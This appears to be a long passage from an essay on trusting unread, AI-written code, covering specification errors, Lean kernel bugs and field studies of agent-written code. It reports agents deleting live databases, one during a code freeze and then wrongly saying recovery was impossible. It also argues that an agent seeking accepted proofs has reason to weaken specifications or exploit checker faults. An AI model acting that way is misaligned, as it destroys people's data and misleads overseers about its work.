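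*LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system that checks students' proofs, found the same tendency. Experts judged that the system's translations misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones, often by fixing a student's small slip. A likely cause is that developers train such translators to produce provable statements, which helps in finding proofs but is harmful when the check is meant to find mistakes.

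### How often language models get specifications wrong

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran another team's method for generating Python programs by way of Dafny, this time with Claude Opus 4.7. On a well-known set of small programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, "verified" meant that Dafny had proved, for example, that they end, but nothing about whether they compute the right answer.

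Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification. This figure is weaker evidence, because a programmer can write a good postcondition without referring to another file. The method's example prompt also gave the language model no postcondition to imitate. The result is therefore a better argument against measuring quality by the acceptance rate than it is evidence of what Opus 4.7 can do.

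Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every proof to refer to the specification, but 11.5% of its fully verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the tests. But the specifications were often faulty even for programs that passed. Of the 1,316 verified programs that passed the hidden tests on the second benchmark, only 535 had specifications that passed further checks for covering the right inputs and excluding wrong outputs.

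In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write a precondition and a postcondition for each of 581 programming contest problems in Verus, a verifier for Rust. They tested each specification by running it on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs, including cases that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every check on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%.

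Writing the specification was often harder for GPT-5.3-Codex than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that the model had specified wrongly, and found that it could solve 153 of them in Python. It was also unreliable at reviewing its own specifications, approving 49 of the 191 wrong ones it was given.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the kinds of mistake using a version of binary search that must return the first position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number is missing. The right-hand column shows how each mistake would affect a proof.

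| Mistake in the specification | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The precondition excludes lists with repeated numbers. | A program that fails on such lists can pass. |
| The postcondition accepts any position of the number, not just the first. | A program that returns the wrong position can pass. |
| The precondition doesn't require the list to be sorted. | A correct binary search fails. |
| The postcondition doesn't allow −1. | Every correct program fails. |

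A specification that demands too much is usually noticed, because nobody can prove that the program meets it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example from mathematics. A natural way of writing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The statement compiles, but no proof of it will. A specification that demands too little causes no such failure, and the weaker it is, the easier it is to satisfy. An agent whose only goal is an accepted proof therefore has a reason to weaken the specification.

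#### Newer models make fewer mistakes

In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues measured how faithfully language models translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. Their main agent ran on GPT-5.2 and could try out its translations in Lean. Its translations compiled 87.2% of the time, but two judging models accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections. By their count, at least 23.8% of the agent's translations compiled but differed in meaning from the textbook.

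Some of these mistakes are subtle. One statement concerned a set of matrices that contains the inverse of each of its members. To keep notation simple, Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the agent's translation, but the conclusion is false for that set.

Access to Lean raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but nearly half of that gain was statements the judges rejected as unfaithful. Lean's error messages helped the agent write valid Lean, which is easier than writing the right theorem.

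Newer models did far better. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra produced translations that compiled 94.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 96.0% of the time. The judge rejected 54 of the translations that compiled, but two language models reviewed those 54 more closely and found real errors in only four. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, the older figures clearly overstate how often current models mistranslate standard mathematics. The older figures may remain a better guide to software, where there is often no textbook statement of what a program should do.

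It may be harder to train language models not to be misled by incorrect code when they write specifications for it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that language models wrote for incorrect programs. When a specification let the incorrect program pass, it was more often because the code had misled the model than because the specification was merely too weak. A team can reduce this risk by having an agent write the specification before any code exists.

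### When the formal model differs from the code

The earlier proof of binary search treated positions in the list as ideal whole numbers, so it would work just as well for the version that computes the midpoint as $(lo + hi)/2$ and can overflow. Suppose $lo$ is 1.5 billion and $hi$ is 2.0 billion. The sum is too large for a 32-bit number, so on most machines it wraps around:

$$3{,}500{,}000{,}000 - 2^{32} = -794{,}967{,}296.$$

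Half of that is −397,483,648, so the program tries to read a list entry at a negative position. Every step of the proof is valid, but the proof assumes that sums never overflow, and on a real machine they can.

In 2006 Joshua Bloch, an engineer at Google, reported that his binary search in Java's standard library had contained this bug for about nine years. A version that Jon Bentley proved correct in his book *Programming Pearls* had the same bug.

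A formal model of a program that runs on several computers at once can be wrong in many more ways. Engineers often describe such systems in TLA+, a language for writing down a system's possible states and the steps between them. A tool called a model checker then searches those states for one that breaks a stated rule. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write TLA+ models of real systems from their source code.

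In SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, the benchmark's developers describe asking Claude to model Etcd, a database that uses the Raft method to keep copies of its data in agreement. The result passed the syntax checks and ran in the model checker, but it was essentially the model printed in the appendix of the original Raft paper, with very little specific to Etcd.

To detect this, the developers record a real system as it runs. They split the record into single steps, each made up of the state before, the action and the state after. They then check whether the formal model permits each step. Leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax across eleven systems, but averaged around 46% on conformance to the code and 41% on the systems' correctness rules.

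Claude Sonnet made this kind of mistake when it modeled ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other programs. ZooKeeper's servers vote to elect a leader, and the real code replaces a server's old vote when a new one arrives. Sonnet's model kept both votes, so it could reach states that ZooKeeper never reaches. It also merged two steps that ZooKeeper performs separately, which left out states that occur in every round of an election. A proof about this model would not rule out a bug that appears only in those missing states.

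Those scores measure language models without an agent. The same team later built an agent for the task, and SIGOPS reports that it achieved full conformance scores on the benchmark. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent adds logging to the real program, records it running, and repairs the formal model until it permits everything in the recordings. An agent could cheat by writing a formal model that permits anything, so the model checker must also confirm that the formal model never enters an invalid state.

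Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems and reproduced all of them in the real code. It also identified where a project deliberately departs from the standard design. Under the standard Raft rules, a database may report a change as committed only once most servers have saved it to disk. MongoDB can be set to report it sooner to save time, and Specula inferred this weaker rule from the project's history.

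This is a strong reply to the benchmark's low scores, at least for finding bugs. It is weaker support for the claim that a system has no bugs left, because recordings capture only a sample of the system's behavior. In one SysMoBench run, the recordings did not include one of a lock's operations, so they could not show whether the formal model described that operation correctly.

### Bugs in the software underneath

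*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports an experiment in which an agent used fuzzers to attack the version of zlib that Claude had written and verified in Lean. The theorems and documentation were removed first, in case the agent gave up on code it knew to be verified. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code.

The agent did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$, using the extra 24 for its own records. If $n$ is close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to a small number, as the midpoint calculation in binary search can. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes but lets the program write far more. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the bug. The agent also crashed the library's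 ZIP archive reader, which nobody had verified.

Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reviewed and tested three verified systems for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions about things like files and networks. Both studies are good evidence that proof works where engineers apply it, and that they should keep testing everything around it.

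#### Bugs in the proof checker

A bug in a proof assistant's kernel is more worrying because it could affect any theorem. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the proof because of a fault in how it handled certain data types. A forum post by skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account of what followed. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", from which any theorem follows. The developers released a fix an hour after his report.

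Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean (2026) had fixed another such bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Lean (2026) closed off three more ways to prove "False". Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three with the company's internal models.

These bugs don't cast much doubt on ordinary proofs. The three from September need deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly when a proof comes from an untrusted source. But a team that uses unread code is treating its agents as untrusted. Under strong pressure to produce an accepted proof, a capable agent might find it easier to exploit a fault in the checker than to prove a difficult theorem. A proof checker's false acceptance rate is still probably far lower than any test suite's, but it isn't zero, so repeated attempts aren't entirely safe.

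### How engineers can narrow the gaps

People can review a specification if it is short enough, as experts can for the Signal proofs. But a short theorem may depend on long definitions. Xena describes a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central result in algebra. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

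Even a short specification can hide an omission, as the one-line sorting specification shows. Engineers can therefore test specifications as well as programs. *VerusEval* (2026) checks that a specification accepts correct outputs, rejects wrong ones and excludes invalid inputs. Testing the sorting specification with a single wrong output, the empty list, would have exposed the fault. A team could also ask an agent for a program that does the least work while still meeting the specification, then check whether it does what they want.

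Tolmach and Klaus recommend connecting the formal model to the code by mechanical translation, using an ordinary program with fixed rules. Slides from Lean describe such a tool, Aeneas, which translates programs written in the safe part of Rust into Lean. Microsoft uses it to verify its main encryption library. If engineers find a mistake in one of the rules, they can correct it for every program at once, but they have to find and fix each mistake in a language model's translations separately. The Anthropic and Theorem study and the Signal project further narrowed the gap between model and code by verifying machine code, though their proofs still depend on an accurate formal model of the processor.

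Differential fuzzing takes less work. A tool runs the formal model and the real program on the same random inputs and compares the results. Andrews and Zhang used it to check their Lean copies of Python's functions against the originals. *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* describes a similar method at MongoDB, where engineers used a TLA+ specification to generate tests for two versions of an algorithm, one in C++ and one in Go. These methods bring back the limits of sampling, because matching runs only put an upper bound on how often the model and the program disagree.

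Independent checkers help protect against kernel bugs. Programmers have written kernels for Lean in C++, in Rust and in Lean itself. One of the Rust checkers, nanoda, did not have the bug behind the Collatz disproof. But it accepted one of the false proofs from September, so separately written checkers can share mistakes, as separately written programs do. Lean (2026) warns that one proof can exploit unrelated bugs in two checkers at once, as Kumar demonstrated. Even so, every additional checker makes a false proof harder to construct, and running one takes little effort.

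Finally, engineers can turn existing tests into specifications, as the Anthropic and Theorem study did with fuzzing harnesses. Such harnesses are attractive because people wrote them for the real program before any agent had a reason to weaken them, but the proofs don't cover anything the harnesses fail to check.

### Which properties people can state

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* explains why verification has succeeded with some kinds of software and hardly at all with others. A system suits verification if it has a clear boundary, if designers and users agree on what should happen there, and if the specification changes little during development. Compilers, encryption libraries, parsers and the small cores of operating systems fit this description. Most business software doesn't, because people keep changing their minds about what it should do.

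Some properties are easy to state even for business software. The table gives examples from the voucher shop.

| Property | Statement | What a proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No crashes | The checkout ends normally for every basket. | Whether the total is right |
| Round trip | Saving an order and loading it again gives the same order. | Whether the order was right when the program saved it |
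| Equivalence | The fast pricing program always gives the same total as the simple one. | Whether the simple program is right |
| Fair prices | Customers with the same basket and voucher pay the same. | Whether the voucher rules are fair |
| Ease of use | A customer can always remove a voucher in two clicks. | Whether customers notice the button |

The first three statements capture most of what engineers mean by the property. Agents can probably write them reliably, since the same few forms recur across programs, and a person can check them quickly.

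The last two statements cover only part of the property. The owner could add more rules about fairness, but customers may disagree about whether new customers should get larger discounts than loyal ones. No proof can settle that disagreement, though Dijkstra's formal notation would make it easier to see. To find out whether the program is easy to use, the owner has to watch people shop with it.

Even when a property has a standard name, somebody has to choose it. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything, an engineer must decide whether to prove that the queue has no memory errors, that items leave it in the correct order, or that the program never gets stuck. The engineer must also decide whether the proof may assume that the computer never runs out of memory. An agent can list and explain these choices, but the right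 answers depend on what the queue is for.

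## Does machine-written software fail more often in use?

Seemann argues that unread code should do better than the human system. Tests and proofs can't show whether it does, because both leave some failures for users to find. Somebody has to count those failures and compare them with the failures of software that people wrote.

A fair comparison would give agents and people the same tasks, put their code through the same checks, and have customers use it equally heavily for the same length of time. The voucher shop could list 200 small features, toss a coin for each to decide whether an agent or an engineer builds it, and count the failures in each group over a year. The published evidence differs from this in several ways.

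| Evidence | How it falls short |
|---|---|
| Later fixes to merged code | Agents and people do different tasks, and somebody has to notice a fault before fixing it. |
| Reverts | Engineers mostly revert a change for faults that appear soon after release. |
| Security scans | A tool's warning is not a failure, and tools miss many flaws. |
| Projects that adopt AI | Their size, staff and pace may change at the same time. |
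| Surveys | Managers give impressions, often with no matching figure for human-written code. |
| Published incidents | Companies choose which incidents to explain, and few record who wrote the code. |

Even within one project, agent-written and human-written code get different checks. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares reviews of agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories. Among the pull requests that got a review, people were the only reviewers for 25% of the human-written ones and 8% of the agent-written ones.

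### How often software written by people fails

People have left serious faults in software that they tested for years. *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 found severe vulnerabilities in projects that had been through millions of hours of fuzzing. Some had gone undetected for decades, so people must have written them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let companies search their own software with a newer model, Mythos. By June the project had found many more vulnerabilities, some dangerous, but almost none had a patch. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) finds the data suspicious and objects that Anthropic won't release the details.

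These discoveries make published defect densities, such as Praxis's 0.04 defects per thousand lines, a poor baseline, because tools for finding defects are now much better. But a flaw that no user encounters in twenty years hardly affects reliability, though it may matter a great deal to an attacker.

Outages are closer to what users experience. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Outlook, failed worldwide. ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026) reports that the bug responsible came from a fix Microsoft had prepared in July for the gateway servers in front of its online services. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three ordinary conditions then coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. As servers stopped responding,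 the system sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which then failed too. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) adds that over 80% of the gateways were down within two hours and that the outage lasted almost a day.

The next day, American aviation authorities stopped all departures for more than four hours after a flood of connection attempts made old network equipment unstable. Woodruff counts seven organisations with major outages in five days.

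Microsoft said that AI agents were not responsible for its outage. Woodruff takes the outage as an example of what human-written, properly reviewed code can do. That is probably right, but Microsoft's statement doesn't establish that a person wrote every line of the July fix. An earlier outage has a clearer published cause. *AI code quality* (Adron Hall, 2026) describes how a fault in Amazon's automated address system disrupted its cloud service in October 2025. Two processes, both ordinary automation rather than AI-written code, interfered with each other and erased the address of a database service that many others relied on.

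AI may still have contributed indirectly to some of the November outages. Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news* mentions reports that Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) told Congress the outages were related to fixing vulnerabilities. If models find flaws faster than engineers can safely repair them, hurried repairs could cause new failures. But the blog found explicit reporting of such a link for only one incident, at the NSA.

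Microsoft's bug also shows how easily a study can miss a serious fault. It did no visible harm for over three months, so a researcher who followed the July fix for 30 days would have recorded a success.

### What happens to code after it is merged

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. The researchers took pull requests that popular open-source projects had merged by the end of June 2025 and looked for later pull requests that repaired them within 30 days. A candidate had to be labelled as a fix and edit at least one of the same files. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether it repaired the earlier change. One of the researchers checked a sample of the fixes the model had accepted and agreed with 90% of them, both for agents' code and for people's.

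By this measure, 3.68% of 2,012 agent-written changes needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human-written ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

A difference in tasks could produce a gap of this size by itself. Suppose that 6% of new features and 1% of documentation changes need a fix, whoever writes them. If new features make up half of the agents' changes and a quarter of people's, and the rest are documentation, then 3.5% of the agents' changes need a fix and 2.25% of people's do. But new features may actually make up a smaller share of the agents' changes than of people's, because developers give agents a lot of routine work. If so, the study understates the agents' disadvantage.

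The number of fixes also depends on how easy they are to make. For about 70% of the fixes, the agent that wrote the faulty change also opened the pull request that fixed it. A developer who can have an agent repair a small fault in minutes may fix faults they would otherwise have left.

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 agent-written and 2,275 human-written pull requests merged into Python projects, and found that the agents' were no more likely to introduce bugs. They searched later commits for words such as "bug" and "fix", then traced the lines those commits changed back to the commits that had introduced them. In each of four periods, agents' pull requests were less likely to contain the source of a bug, but the difference was tiny and was statistically significant in only one period.

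This method is less precise. It counts a commit that says "fix spelling" as a bug fix. It also can't trace a repair that only adds lines, so it would miss the fault if an agent forgot to check whether a voucher had expired. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' method is better at matching a repair to the change that needed it, but it misses faults that surface after a month. The agents in both studies are from 2025, and any difference between them and people is modest.

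*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, appears to favour agents much more strongly. It measures how often an agent made the last edit to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Claude Code made that last edit 0.33 times as often as its share of commits would predict, and two other agents did so 0.38 and 0.56 times as often.

But the census counts only the fixes that people made. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, people made 27% of the fixes to agents' changes and 89% of the fixes to human changes. Suppose that the census projects divide the work in the same way, that agents make a small share of all commits, and that their code needs exactly as many fixes as people's. The expected ratio is then

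$$\frac{0.27}{0.89} \approx 0.3.$$

The low ratios may therefore mean only that agents repair much of their own code. In the census, bug fixes also became more frequent in 18 of 20 projects after they adopted Claude Code, which could mean that the projects had more bugs or that they fixed more old ones.

#### Google's records

Google's data have two advantages over these studies. Its tools record who wrote each piece of code, and everyone's code goes through the same review and build system. Tran and colleagues found that engineers reverted AI-generated C++ changes about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones, even though the AI-generated changes were larger, with a median of 89 lines against 33.

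Before release, the AI-generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often and drew 1.92 times as many review comments that had to be resolved before submission. Tran and colleagues conclude that reviewers and automated checks catch most fatal errors in time. If so, the low revert rate is reassuring for teams that review model-written code thoroughly, but it is weak evidence about code that nobody reads. The revert rate also misses faults that stay hidden for months, as when Microsoft's gateways failed and its engineers could not simply undo a change from July.

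Over the year, the processor use of AI-generated functions also grew about 5% more than that of human-written functions, and their memory use grew about 8% more. This leaves less spare capacity when demand is high, though it isn't itself a failure.

#### Acceptance, survival and later work

Projects merge agents' pull requests less often than people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that 76.8% of 31,268 agent-written pull requests were merged, compared with 82.8% of 6,135 human-written ones. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that Claude Code's pull requests were also merged less often than human-written ones from the same people and projects. But a rejected change never reaches users, and maintainers reject changes for many reasons. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a manual analysis that found the agent had failed at its task in only 35.7%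 of rejections.

Other researchers measure how long code lasts before somebody changes it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) follows 648,959 lines in 215 projects and finds that developers modified agents' lines at a rate about 17% lower than people's. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that such results depend heavily on which code is counted. When code that projects had copied from elsewhere was included, the share of human lines that were later modified rose from 30% to 50%. Code can also last because nobody uses it, so survival is a poor measure of reliability.

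A randomised trial avoids the problem of different tasks. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers wrote code with or without an AI assistant, and other developers then extended it without AI. The trial found no reliable evidence that the AI-assisted code was harder or easier to extend. This result is relevant to Naur's worry about programs that only their builders can change. But the trial did not measure failures in use, the assistants were older than today's agents, and the developers using them knew what they had written.

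### Security flaws

The security evidence is also inconclusive. Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 675 security-related changes by agents and found a few recurring weaknesses. One was path traversal, in which an attacker uses a crafted file name to reach files outside the permitted folder. The study had no matching set of human changes, so it shows which weaknesses to look for but not whether agents do worse than people.

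*AIRA* (2026) compares 300 files from agents' pull requests with 300 human-written files from before 2022. The agents' files averaged 0.27 serious findings each, and the human files averaged 0.20. The excess came from JavaScript, where the agents' rate was three times the human rate. In Python the rates were almost equal, and in TypeScript the result reversed when the analysis left out a single human-written file. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026), which matches likely AI code with similar human code, also finds that the difference varies by language.

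So this evidence doesn't show whether models write less secure or more secure code overall. A team can learn more by scanning its own code in the languages it uses.

### More changes can mean more failures

A company could have fewer faults per change and still have more failures, because agents let it make many more changes. In the table's hypothetical example, a team makes 100 changes a month by hand, with the human fix rate that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured, and agents then triple its output.

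| Changes a month | Share that need a fix | Number that need a fix |
|---|---|---|
| 100 by people | 2.34% | 2.3 |
| 300 by agents, at the agents' measured rate | 3.68% | 11.0 |
| 300 by agents, at the human rate | 2.34% | 7.0 |
| 300 by agents, at 0.9 times the human rate | 2.11% | 6.3 |
| 300 by agents, at a third of the human rate | 0.78% | 2.3 |

To triple its output without more faults, the team would have to cut its faults per change by two thirds. None of the field studies shows an improvement of that size that holds up. This standard is a little too strict for agents, because some of the extra changes repair old faults, and customers may accept a few more failures in exchange for three times as many improvements.

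*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with comparable projects that did not. Adopting Cursor led projects to add 1.84 times as many lines of code. It had no significant direct effect on warnings from code-checking tools, but warnings increased as projects grew. Code complexity rose by 9% even after the researchers accounted for growth.

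DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, studies whole organisations. Woodruff reports that its 2025 research linked AI adoption with faster delivery and lower stability. The link may not be causal, because teams under pressure to ship quickly may both adopt AI sooner and cause more failures.

He also cites a much more alarming figure from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams. On teams that used AI heavily, production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, to about 3.4 times the earlier level. Because this is a rate per pull request, a larger number of changes can't explain the rise. But the rise is far greater than the gap between agents and people in the open-source studies, so the agents' code alone probably didn't cause it.

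Overloaded reviewers are a plausible cause, because median review time on those teams rose about fivefold. If agents submit more changes than a team can review carefully, its reviewers may skim everything, including the changes that people wrote. Both kinds of code would then fail more often, and a study comparing the two within the team would find no difference. This is the strongest reason to count a team's total failures as well as its failures per change.

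### What managers report

In July and August 2026, the research firm Coleman Parkes surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop critical software. It did so for Undo, which sells debugging tools and so benefits if companies worry about bugs. The main result was that 81% said their organisation had suffered an outage or another failure in a live system in the previous six months that was, in Stokel-Walker's words, "linked to its use of AI-coding tools" (*AI code causes real world production outages*, 2026).

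"Linked to" could cover a bug in generated code, bad advice from a chatbot, or an agent that deleted the wrong file. The figure also doesn't show how often human-written code failed.

A high percentage is to be expected even if AI code is no worse than human code. Suppose agents write half of a company's code and each incident is equally likely to come from either half. A company with three incidents in six months would then have an 87.5% chance of at least one from the agents' half, because $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$. Large companies with complicated software probably have more than three.

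New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, also surveyed technology leaders. According to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, they rated AI-generated code above their own engineers' code at review, but a large majority of organisations had at least one production failure tied to it in six months. They also reported that AI-generated code introduced close to twice as many critical problems in live systems as peer-reviewed human code. Google needed detailed authorship records to compare the two. Few companies have such records, so the leaders' answers are probably estimates.

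Both surveys are still evidence that failures involving AI tools are common and worry experienced managers, but neither survey can show that the tools made failures more common.

### Three documented failures

In 2025 sketch.dev, a company that makes a coding agent, had an outage after a model moved a block of code from one file to another. Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, describes how the model changed one word, "break", to "continue". The first tells a program to leave a loop, and the second to start the next round. The code worked roughly like this:

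```
while True:
    item, error = read_next()
    if error:
        log(error)
        break        # the model wrote "continue"
    process(item)
```

With "break", the program records an error and stops, but with "continue" it retried and recorded the same error in an endless loop that crashed the system.

A test in which every read fails would have caught this, and so would an attempt to prove that the loop ends. The simplest check would have been a tool that compares the moved block with the original, since a move shouldn't change any words. flyingpenguin's *Let AI Dangle* quotes the company's account that reviewers missed the change, and that the same kind of error had caught its author out before LLMs existed. Still, a person would normally cut and paste the block, while a model usually retypes it, so the model was more likely to make this mistake. A harness that lets agents move text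 without retyping it would remove most of the risk.

In the best-known failure of July 2025, an agent from the programming platform Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) reports that the agent said recovery was impossible, but an ordinary rollback worked. Restricting the agent's access would have prevented the deletion, but testing the finished program would not have, because faulty code wasn't involved. Hackaday's *Vibe coding goes wrong as AI wipes entire database* (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive as saying that the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

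People delete live databases by accident too, usually because they think they are working on a copy. A competent engineer who knew about the freeze would have been less likely to do it, and much less likely to tell the customer the data was gone without first trying to restore it. Agents can also do this damage quickly. Woodruff mentions one that, in April 2026, deleted a start-up's database and all its backup volumes in nine seconds.

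The third case is disputed. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused a 13-hour outage at the company's cloud business in December by "deleting and then recreating" part of its environment. Adron Hall describes the affected service more narrowly as Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. Amazon blames badly configured access controls, but both explanations can be true, since an agent can delete only what its permissions allow. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) notes that Amazon has since adopted peer review for access to live systems. A reviewer might well have stopped the deletion, whether an agent or an engineer had proposed it.

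Only the sketch.dev outage came from code that a model wrote. In the other two cases, an agent had the power to change a live system, which is a separate risk from shipping unread code. A team can avoid most of that risk by not giving agents that power.

### Data that would settle the matter

A large company could run the coin-toss experiment with three groups: changes written by engineers, agent-written changes that a person reviews, and agent-written changes that nobody reads. The third group is essential because the studies so far mostly mix reviewed and unreviewed agent code. All three groups would go through the same automatic checks. Investigators who weren't told whether an engineer or an agent wrote the code would trace each failure to its source and record how many customers it affected. They would need to follow the changes for at least a year to catch faults like Microsoft's.

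The company would need about 2,500 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 2.34% and 3.68%. At Stripe's rate of 1,300 agent-written pull requests a week, it would fill the two agent groups in four weeks. To measure the effect on reviewers, it would also have to randomly assign whole teams to use agents or not, and compare each team's total failures.

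Severe outages are much rarer. If one human-written change in 10,000 causes one, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 235,000 changes in each group. Very few companies could run an experiment of that size. Google, whose study covered 3.52 million changes, could at least match past outages to its records of who wrote the failed code.

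## Can a person answer for code they have not read?

Anyone can accept the blame for a program's failures by signing their name. But explaining or repairing a failure requires knowledge of the program, and preventing one requires the power to hold back a release. An engineer who hasn't read the code needs to get that knowledge and power some other way.

### How much one engineer could read

In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had reviewed their own work. After allowing for the developers' ability, Kemerer and Paulk found that reading 200 lines an hour or fewer was effective, catching more than half of the defects in code. They did not assign reading speeds at random, so some of the benefit may come from other habits of people who read slowly.

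A reviewer who carefully reads 200 lines an hour can cover 1,600 in an eight-hour day. The agents that Carlini used to build his C compiler wrote 100,000 lines in two weeks, or about 7,100 a day. Reviewing each day's output at that rate would take 36 hours, so it would need four and a half full-time reviewers. His project was unusually intensive, but an ordinary engineer also runs out of time quickly. An engineer who reviews code for two hours a day can read 400 lines. The median AI-generated C++ change at Google is 89 lines, so that is enough time for four or five such changes.

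Reading for longer may not help much. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, a summary by a vendor of review tools, reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a change exceeded 200 lines. Large changes may contain more routine code, and so fewer defects per line to find. Liz Fong-Jones of Honeycomb, the monitoring company that Majors co-founded, says in LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) that people who review code all day get tired and "start stamping" everything. Honeycomb's pull requests doubled in a year while its engineering staff grew by about 40%. Its compliance rules require a person to review every change, and the backlog is growing.

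Careful reading also misses a lot. LeadDev cites research by Capers Jones from 2008, in which formal inspections found 60% to 65% of the defects still in a program, compared with around 30% for most forms of testing. If tests catch 30% of defects and an inspection independently catches 60% of the rest, 28% remain:

$$0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28.$$

Without the inspection, 70% of defects remain, two and a half times as many. Tests alone would have to catch 72% to make up for the missing inspection. A team whose agents write far more tests than programmers did in 2008 may be able to do that. A formal inspection is also slower and more thorough than most code review today, so a team that gives up ordinary review probably loses less than these figures suggest.

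In *Fragments*, Fowler writes that code review steers the codebase and lets people bring several perspectives to a product. He doesn't think the point of review is to catch bugs. Better tests can't replace the benefits he describes, though a team could get some of them by discussing specifications instead of code.

Asking a model for help may not lead reviewers to find more of the serious defects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which reviews written by LLMs led expert developers to find more minor problems, but no more of the serious ones, and saved them no time.

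### What people understand of code a model wrote

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short Java program by hand, write another with a chat model, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted small faults in all three programs, such as a number that was off by one, and asked the participants to find them. The participants had not known this task was coming.

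| Program | Share of faults found | Average time spent looking | Share of marks that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with a model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

The unseen program had five faults and the others had four, so the times aren't exactly comparable. The last row is closest to the situation of an engineer who has signed for unread code and then has to find a fault in it.

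These results are weaker evidence against leaving code unread than they first appear. Using the model saved the participants about ten minutes of programming on average, and they later spent only half a minute longer looking for faults. With programs this small, a developer could reasonably wait to understand the code until something breaks. But each task involved writing only a single method. Nobody could come to understand 100,000 lines in four minutes, and some participants expected the difference in understanding to grow with the size of the program.

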